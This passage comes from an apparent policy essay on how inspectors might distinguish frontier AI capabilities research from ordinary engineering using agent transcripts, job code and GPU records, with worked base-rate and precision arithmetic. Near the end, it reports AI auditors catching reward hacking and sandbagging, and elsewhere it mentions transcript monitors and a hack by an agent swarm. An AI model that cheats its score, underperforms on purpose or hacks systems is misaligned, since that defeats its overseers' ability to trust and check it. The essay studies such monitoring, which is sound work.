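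One careful person can check whether a command failed, but for a judgment such as purpose, several people should label the same sessions, and their agreement should be measured first. Raw agreement can be misleading because reviewers who call nearly everything ordinary will usually agree by chance. If two reviewers each labeled 5% of sessions as research at random, they would still agree on 90.5% of all sessions. Krippendorff's alpha, one of the measures in the guide, corrects for this. If the reviewers actually agreed on 94% of sessions, alpha would be about 0.37, meaning that their agreement covered only about 37% of the distance between chance and perfect agreement.

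A score that low would suggest a problem with the definition, which a better scanner wouldn't fix. Westover and Sheffield could use this test to check whether experts mostly agree on how to apply their definition. The test would take a few reviewers perhaps a week.

Once the reviewers agree, their labels can serve as the standard for measuring the scanner's precision and the share of research it finds. Those measurements apply only to the setup tested. Dubois and colleagues advise repeating the validation after any change of model, since models can apply the same definition differently.

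Anthropic has used a model to label a large number of sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent. The model reads each transcript and classifies the session by purpose into one of nine kinds of work. Operating software makes up 17% of sessions, planning or exploring 14%, and analysis or prose 13%. Anthropic compared the labels with automatic measurements and found that more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes.

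That is encouraging for activity labels, but the check worked because Claude Code automatically counts the lines an agent adds and deletes. There is no automatic record of whether those lines were meant for the next frontier model, so a purpose label can only be checked against people's judgment or what the company later does with the code.

### Measuring how much research AI leads

Anthropic has also used Claude to grade how much of its own research AI carries out. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the method and results. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader placed it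 on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human intervention). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise.

By August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none of it was fully autonomous. Wheatley explains that leading involves more consequential decisions than collaborating does, such as what direction to take the research.

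These figures don't show that Claude can tell research from ordinary engineering. Anthropic started with tasks it already regarded as model development and asked who was doing them, whereas an inspector would start with all of a company's work and ask which tasks counted as model development. The same procedure could be tried on that question, but that would be a new test. Claude's grading should also be checked for bias, because Claude had helped to do the work it was grading, and Dubois and colleagues note that language models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models.

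The 90% figure also matters to an inspector because, if AI collaborates on nearly all of a lab's research, nearly all of that research should leave some trace in agent logs. A few years ago an inspector would have had to interview engineers to learn why they changed a training script, but now an engineer may have typed the reason into a prompt.

Anthropic already reads those logs routinely, but to find dangerous actions rather than research. IT之家 reports that the company's monitors flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for a closer look, and that about 50 of the highest-priority ones go to human reviewers. If a research monitor worked the same way, people would probably see very few of the doubtful cases.

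Outside evaluators have found the evidence hard to interpret even with good access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to avoid accelerating other AI developers. Logs detailed enough to reveal what a lab is researching are also detailed enough to help its competitors, so outsiders may have to trust an inspector's labels without being able to check them.

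Some measures don't require labelling sessions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking, among other things, capital's share of AI R&D spending. This could show that a lab was automating its research, but not which of its jobs were research.

### Reading the job's code

A scheduler that reads code can recover much of what the job record leaves out. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (October 2025) describes one such system, SchedMate, which predicts how long jobs will run and handles failures. Although SchedMate does not identify a job's purpose, it is a useful test of which facts a language model can extract without human help.

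When a user submits a job, SchedMate gives a language model the launch command, the location of the code and two tools, one to list files and one to read them. The settings are often scattered across several files, so the model reads one file after another until it has enough information. In the paper's example, the command is `python -m train experiment=pile/gpt`. The summary lists a GPT model with 12 layers and a width of 768, a batch size of 256, a learning rate of 0.001, and 80,000 training steps on the Pile, a public collection of text.

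An inspector could use that summary to estimate the model's size. A standard Transformer has roughly 12 times the number of layers times the width squared parameters, excluding its vocabulary table, which here gives about 85 million. Repeating this calculation for every job in a batch would show whether model size varied in regular steps, as in a scaling sweep. The dataset name would show whether a job used the Pile or data such as advertising clicks or insurance claims.

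SchedMate uses the summary to find earlier jobs that resemble the new one, and averages how long they took. In a trace of 500 language model jobs, 85.7% of its estimates were off by less than 100%, compared with 27.7% for an existing method that relied on details such as job and user names. So the code contained useful information that the names did not. These figures don't measure how accurately each setting was extracted, though, and all 500 jobs came from one codebase of about 40,000 lines, which probably made them easier to compare.

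SchedMate also filters irrelevant lines out of job logs, then uses a language model to extract progress figures, such as the time per training step. On 1,000 synthetic logs, half of them full of irrelevant text, it succeeded 84.3% of the time, compared with 59.2% for a language model that read the unfiltered logs. On 300 failed jobs from the real trace, it correctly identified whether infrastructure was the cause about 90% of the time, and about three quarters of the failures it attributed to infrastructure were caused by it. That would help an inspector distinguish restarts after a fault from restarts after a deliberate change.

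Compute is unlikely to be an obstacle. One GPU could process the code of about 480 jobs an hour, while the cluster mentioned earlier receives about 170 an hour, or more than 28,000 a week. The main experiments used a model with only 7 billion parameters, and today's models should do considerably better. Some operators would not have to start collecting code, since the paper reports that the production clusters of Microsoft, SenseTime and the Shanghai AI Laboratory already had the complete source code and logs of every job.

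Harder cases would remain, such as that of the two engineers who each trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a modified attention file, one for laptops and one for the next frontier model. SchedMate's summary has no field for a new algorithm, so the two jobs could get identical summaries. An inspector could add a field for anything in the code that departs from published methods. A language model might fill it in well, but SchedMate's results don't show whether it would.

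### Call, session or project

The share of work that counts as research can depend heavily on the unit an inspector labels. In an invented example, a project to develop a new optimizer has 40 agent sessions. Four change or test the method, and the other 36 fix bugs, clean data and tidy up code. If the inspector labels each session separately, 10% of the sessions count as research, but if the inspector labels the whole project as research, all of them do. The second approach is closer to the statisticians' practice of including routine work that a research project needs.

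Most single tool calls contain too little information to label on their own. Edits such as call 4 in the second trace are exceptions, though even that call is ambiguous without the test that followed it. Calls are more useful as evidence for labeling a larger unit of work.

A single session can also be too small to show why code was written. Richards and colleagues describe a task from Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, that took two sessions. An agent responded to a reviewer's comment in the first and resolved conflicts with other people's changes in the second. Someone reading only the second session would learn almost nothing about why the code existed. Tasks in AgentLogs average 1.7 sessions, and each task typically produces one proposed change to a project.

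The word "session" isn't standard, either. In AgentLogs, it means one run of an agent in response to one request. Other studies call that a turn and often use "session" for the whole conversation. TraceLab, the collection whose prompts were removed, has about nine turns per conversation, so two companies that both reported the share of "sessions" devoted to research could be counting very different things. A rule would have to define the unit as carefully as it defines research.

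Projects are the most natural unit for judging purpose, but the records may not show where one ends. A lab may keep all its training code in one place, and a general-purpose data tool may serve every team. Delegation to sub-agents can also hide the purpose of a task. Wheatley describes agents that delegate dozens of separate tasks, and a sub-agent asked to "make this function faster" may never be told why. It would be sensible to label the original request, pass that label down to the sub-agents, and then use shared code and checkpoints to connect requests into projects.

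### When nobody keeps the transcript

Dean and Larsen's ledger would leave out the transcripts of customers with zero-data-retention agreements. The provider would still know the customer's key, the model and the number of tokens, but a startup designing a new pretraining method and a bank rewriting its payment software could have similar entries.

Dubois and colleagues note that scanners can work in real time as well as on stored logs. If the agreement allowed it, a provider could scan a session while the agent was working, keep the label and discard the text. But without the text, nobody could check a sample by hand or relabel old sessions when the definition changed. The provider would have to validate the scanner on sessions from customers who allow storage, and customers who insist on secrecy may differ from them.

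Aggregate figures are another option. Richards and colleagues cite a study in which Microsoft researchers described 13.5 million conversations with coding agents without releasing any prompts, tool inputs or outputs. Such statistics could show, for example, that a customer's agents were launching more training jobs, but not what the jobs were for.

The gap matters less for the companies that a research rule would mainly target. A frontier lab runs its agents under its own keys, so no customer agreement prevents it from keeping their transcripts. The gap matters more if research moves outside the lab, for instance to a contractor with a no-storage agreement. The contractor would still have its copy of the code and perhaps its own agent logs, which an inspector with the authority to request them could examine.

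### Loops that run their own experiments

The most repetitive agent logs, with the same few calls recurring sometimes for days, come from loops in which an agent runs experiments by itself. Someone gives the agent a training script, a score to improve and a limit on how long each trial may take. The agent edits the script, trains a model, reads the score and keeps the change if the score is better. Otherwise it restores the old version and tries something else.

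Hobbyists, product teams and laboratories all use this method, and the pace of experiments doesn't distinguish them. Karpathy's agent ran about 15 experiments an hour, while YouTube's agents ran about 100 a week. The pace mostly depends on how long each version takes to train and test.

The instructions can be just as uninformative. "Lower the validation loss, five minutes per run" could come from a student with one GPU, a shop improving its search results or a frontier lab screening ideas for its next model. AgentLogs provides little evidence of how common such loops are, because people or outside events started nearly all of its sessions. Scheduled runs are among the rare triggers that together account for 0.1% of sessions.

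A loop has one advantage for an inspector, because a single instruction file may cover hundreds of experiments. If the file states the goal and the model the experiments are for, the inspector could determine the purpose of all of them by reading it once. Session records often lack these files, so a rule could require companies to store them with the log.

The loop may find improvements that are useful beyond its original goal. An agent told to improve a spam filter could find a better optimizer, which another team could then try on a language model. The changes an agent keeps therefore deserve their own label. They are usually far fewer than the experiments it runs. Only about 3% of the experiments by Karpathy's agent led to improvements, so a reviewer could skip the rest and check whether those improvements appeared in anyone's larger training runs.

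## How often ordinary work would be flagged by mistake

Almost every sign described so far also appears in ordinary engineering, so an inspector who relies on these signs will flag some ordinary work. Three numbers determine what share of the flags are right: the base rate, the detection rate (the share of research records that the test catches) and the false positive rate. Bayes' rule combines them:

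precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

The numerator is the share of all records that are research and are flagged. The last term adds the share that are ordinary work but are flagged anyway.

### One test in two places

Suppose a test catches 90% of research records and wrongly flags 3% of ordinary ones. Both figures are assumptions, though Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier had a false positive rate of about 3% on the easier task of recognizing training. The table shows the results of applying the test to 100,000 records from a general cloud provider, where 1 record in 1,000 is research, and to 100,000 from a frontier laboratory, where 70% are.

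| | Cloud provider | Frontier laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Research records | 100 | 70,000 |
| Research records flagged | 90 | 63,000 |
| Ordinary records flagged | 2,997 | 900 |
| Precision | 2.9% | 98.6% |
| Research among unflagged records | 0.01% | 19% |

At the provider, an inspector would investigate 33 ordinary records for every research record. At the laboratory, almost every flagged record is research, but so are nearly a fifth of the records that pass. Missed research is therefore a bigger concern for an inspector there than false accusations.

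The base rates are also assumptions. The laboratory's 70% is close to the 71% of non-idle chips that Dean and Larsen's example company uses for capabilities research. But the 71% is a share of compute, and the share of records could be very different.

With this test, half the flags are right when about 3% of records are research. A laboratory could approach that level if a ban worked. If its research records fell to between 1% and 10% of their earlier number, as Scher guesses, and its 30,000 ordinary records stayed the same, the share of flags that are right would drop from 99% to between 41% and 88%.

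Security researchers have known about this problem for decades. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) calculated what share of alarms from break-in detection software would be real. The example was a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write about a million log records a day. If there were two attempted break-ins a day, each affecting about ten records, about 20 of the million records would show an attempted break-in. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for about two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real.

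The detection rate mattered much less than the false-positive rate. With false positives at 1 in 100,000, a detector that caught only 70% of intrusions would still be right in 58% of its alarms. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor in such systems. For the cloud provider, too, raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would lift precision only from 2.9% to 3.2%.

People also stop responding to alarms that are usually wrong, and at the cloud provider 97% of alarms would be false. Axelsson knew of no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills suggested that most would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

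In an earlier version of the work, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson advised designers to leave out any rule with even a remote chance of flagging harmless activity. This advice would exclude most signs in job records if an inspector used them alone. For instance, repeated similar jobs used nearly half the GPU-hours on the Vector Institute's cluster.

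Somebody also has to read the flagged records. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of a hack by a swarm of AI agents, which left about 1,300 transcripts. METR spent roughly $400,000 using AI to read them, or about $300 per transcript. At that price, checking the provider's 3,087 flags would cost more than $900,000. Most flags should be far cheaper to check, because many of METR's transcripts ran to millions of tokens and the agents had also left 1.2 million file fragments on a message board. Even so, an inspector with a fixed budget would spend nearly all of it checking ordinary work.

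### Jobs and GPU-hours give different answers

The calculation above counts every record equally, but one job may use a single chip for two minutes and another may use a thousand chips for a week. This matters in the Acme trace, whose Kalos cluster ran about 20,000 GPU jobs. The shares given in *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* imply that about 640 of these were pretraining and 18,580 were evaluation. Suppose that the pretraining jobs are research, the evaluation jobs are ordinary, and all of them go through the same assumed test.

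| | Pretraining | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 640 | 18,580 |
| Jobs flagged | 576 | 557 |
| Share of cluster's GPU time | 94.0% | 0.8% |
| Flagged, as share of cluster's GPU time | 84.6% | 0.02% |

The test wrongly flags 557 small jobs, almost as many as there were pretraining jobs in total. About half of the jobs it flags are research, but they account for more than 99.9% of the flagged GPU time, assuming that flagged jobs are of average size for their type.

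This example only illustrates the arithmetic. The evaluation jobs tested the laboratory's own checkpoints, so they were part of developing its models, and a reviewer could reasonably label most of them research. If the definition of research included all of them, none of the 557 flags would be a mistake, and the share of jobs that count as research would rise from 3% to 96%.

GPU-hours are the natural unit for a cap on compute, but the number of flagged jobs matters more under a ban because each of the 557 flags could lead to a suspended job.

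The 64 pretraining jobs that the test fails to flag would use 9.4% of the cluster's GPU time if they were of average size, and more if they included the largest jobs.

Weighting by GPU time helps at Kalos because a few huge jobs use most of the cluster's GPU time. Single-GPU jobs took less than 2% of GPU time on both Acme clusters, but more than 68% in an older Alibaba trace that the Acme paper uses for comparison. In a cluster like Alibaba's, false alarms on small ordinary jobs would remain a large share of the flagged GPU-hours.

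### Combining several signs

One weak sign may not justify a flag, but several together might. The usual way to combine signs is to use each one's likelihood ratio, which is how often it appears in research divided by how often it appears in ordinary work. The assumed test has a ratio of 90 ÷ 3 = 30. The odds that the work is research after seeing a sign are the odds beforehand multiplied by the sign's ratio.

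Suppose an inspector at the cloud provider examines a batch of jobs, and that one batch in 1,000 is research. The odds that this batch is research therefore start at 1 to 999. The rates below are invented.

| Sign | Research batches | Ordinary batches | Likelihood ratio | Probability of research so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model sizes rise in regular steps | 40% | 2% | 20 | 2% |
| Training from scratch on web text | 80% | 8% | 10 | 17% |
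| A larger run reuses the result | 30% | 2% | 15 | 75% |

The three ratios multiply to 3,000, which makes the odds 3,000 to 999, or about 3 to 1. No single sign would have raised the odds nearly that high. At the frontier laboratory, where the odds start at 7 to 3, the regular steps in model size alone would bring the probability to 98%.

The absence of a sign is also evidence. If the inspector looks for a larger run and doesn't find one, the ratio is 70 ÷ 98, or about 0.71, because 70% of research batches and 98% of ordinary ones have no larger run. This lowers the probability that the batch is research from 17% to about 13%. An inspector who multiplies the ratios for only the signs that are present will overestimate that probability.

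Because a larger run may not start for months, the inspector also has to decide when to act. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond to signs of hacking. When hackers are a tiny share of users, acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. In the example above, an inspector might note the batch at 2%, look at its code at 17%, and question the company only at 75%.

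### When one sign brings another with it

Multiplying the ratios works only if the signs are independent within each group. One sign must not make another more likely, either among research batches or among ordinary batches. In job records, the signs are often not independent.

For example, a team that trains models of many sizes will usually test them all, whether it is studying language models or deciding how large an advertising model should be. Suppose matching sets of evaluation jobs appear in 40% of research batches and 2% of ordinary ones, the same rates as for regular steps in model size. Each sign alone multiplies the odds of research by 20, so an inspector who treats the two as independent multiplies the odds by 400 and gets a 29% probability that the batch is research.

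But suppose also that, among batches with regular steps in model size, the evaluation jobs appear in 95% of the research and 90% of the ordinary work. Once the inspector has seen the sweep, the evaluations multiply the odds of research by only 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06. The correct probability is 2.1%, barely higher than after the sweep alone. Treating the two signs as independent overstates this probability almost fourteenfold.

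Counting flags on related jobs as separate evidence quickly inflates the estimated probability of research. The twelve tasks in rlind's invented sweep came from one command and ran the same script. If the assumed test flags one of them, the probability of research at the cloud provider is 2.9%. An inspector who counted a second flag as fresh evidence would raise it to 47%, and to 96% after a third. But whatever misled the test about one task, perhaps an unusual learning rate schedule, would probably mislead it about all twelve.

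Grouping related jobs into batches or projects before weighing them avoids the worst of this problem. For signs that still overlap, an inspector could measure how often each combination occurs, or fit a statistical model such as a logistic regression, which can give less weight to a sign that adds little to the others. Both methods require many records whose purpose is already known.

### An estimate of 6% for a company's total

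Dean and Larsen think their basic method of logging and auditing compute is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to misreport. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit error to about 6%, even under that pressure. This figure is for error in a company's total, which is different from error in its individual records.

The 6% figure concerns the disclosed split between capabilities work and everything else. It is neither a false positive rate nor the share of jobs an auditor would mislabel. A disclosure can also be wrong because it leaves out hidden compute, which even perfect classification wouldn't reveal. Lifland treats checking for hidden compute as a separate step.

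The 6% is an estimate for a proposed system, based on argument rather than measurement. Dean and Larsen published quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal. The figure is probably best read as a guess about what good auditing could achieve.

The 6% in their one-line summary of the estimate is also ambiguous. If it means 6 percentage points of all compute, a company that reports 15%, the cap in their example, could be using 21%, which is 40% more than its allowance. If it means 6% of the reported capabilities figure, the true share would be at most about 16%, an error that a cap could tolerate much more easily.

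A company's reported total can be accurate even when some of the labels behind it are wrong, because the two kinds of mistake partly cancel. Suppose a company actually uses 20% of its compute for capabilities research, and the assumed test makes the same errors per GPU-hour as it does per record. The test would miss 2 percentage points of the research and wrongly add 2.4 points from the other 80%, so the company would report 20.4%. That total is only 0.4 points too high, but about an eighth of the compute counted as capabilities research is ordinary work. At a company that actually uses 66%, there is more research to miss and less ordinary work to mislabel, so the reported share would be 60.4%, or 5.6 points too low.

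An auditor who knew the test's error rates could correct the total:

true share = (reported share − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

For the company that reports 60.4%, this gives (60.4 − 3) ÷ (90 − 3), or 66%. The auditor still wouldn't know which jobs the test had mislabelled, but a cap depends only on the total. Dean and Larsen want every disclosure to include an estimate of its error rate and a list of discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. They also want companies to publish these disclosures in a form that carries penalties for misreporting, which would give companies a reason to measure the error carefully.

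### What a proper test would need

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an error rate for telling capabilities research from ordinary engineering. The closest figures are for other tasks, such as detecting undeclared work. Kimpson's monitor for that task had one false alarm every 8.8 hours, and if that rate held on each of 10,000 chips, an inspector would get about 27,000 false alarms a day.

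OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a study in which AI auditors read agent logs for reward hacking, in which an agent earns a good score by cheating. The auditors caught about 98% of the reward hacking, but raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. They also caught 71 to 81% of cases of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, though all of those cases were synthetic. The same auditors are unlikely to be much better at judging purpose, because logs usually show cheating but often don't show the reason for an experiment.

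A proper study would start with records labelled by purpose, from product companies as well as laboratories. Without the product companies' records, researchers couldn't estimate how often the test would flag an insurer's chatbot or a shop's search engine. Those records are also relatively easy to label. At a company that has never tried to build a general-purpose model, nearly every flag is a mistake, so reviewers would need to examine only the few that might be correct.

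The study would also need ordinary work from the laboratories, such as fine-tuning for customers and maintaining servers. If all the research came from laboratories and all the ordinary work came from elsewhere, a classifier could score well just by recognizing a laboratory's file names or software, and it would then flag the laboratory's ordinary work as research.

Several people should label each record without seeing the test's result, and the study should report how often they disagree. Suppose two reviewers label 3,000 records. They agree that 2,900 are ordinary and 40 are research, and they disagree about the other 60. The test flags none of the 2,900 and 30 of the 60. The false positive rate is zero if the disputed records count as research, but 30 out of 2,960, or about 1%, if they count as ordinary. A study that dropped the disputed records without saying so would also report zero.

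The study also has to be large enough. If a test's true false positive rate is p, the chance that it makes no mistakes on n independent ordinary records is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a test makes no errors on 3,000 records, we can therefore be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below 0.1%. A single error would raise that limit to about 0.16%.

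Even a false positive rate of 0.1% might not be low enough. At the cloud provider, a test with that rate and 90% detection would have a precision of 47%, so more than half of its flags would be mistakes. To support the rate of 1 in 100,000 from Axelsson's example, the study would need to test 300,000 ordinary records without flagging any of them.

The records also have to be independent, so they can't simply be the last 3,000 lines of a scheduler's log. If the records come in batches of twelve and the test's errors within a batch have a correlation of 0.9, 3,000 records carry about as much information as 275 independent ones. Finding no errors would then support only the claim that the error rate is below about 1.1%. Sampling one record from each of 3,000 batches would avoid this problem, and sampling from many companies would guard against one team's habits dominating the result.

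A low overall false positive rate can also hide a high rate for one group. If one ordinary record in 200 comes from a team running scaling sweeps on advertising models, the test could flag a fifth of that team's records and no other ordinary records, and its overall false positive rate would still be 0.1%. The study should report the rate for each main kind of work, including recommendation models, scientific models and automatic kernel tuning. To support the same 0.1% limit, each kind needs its own 3,000 records with none flagged by mistake.

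The study's precision would be a poor guide to precision elsewhere, because the researchers would have to include a much larger share of research records than most companies have. The assumed test would have a precision of 97% on a sample that is half research, compared with 3% at the cloud provider. The study should report the detection rate and the false positive rate separately, so that each inspector can combine them with a local base rate. Researchers would need to remeasure both rates as engineers adopt new tools, because a method that only researchers use this year may be routine for product teams next year.
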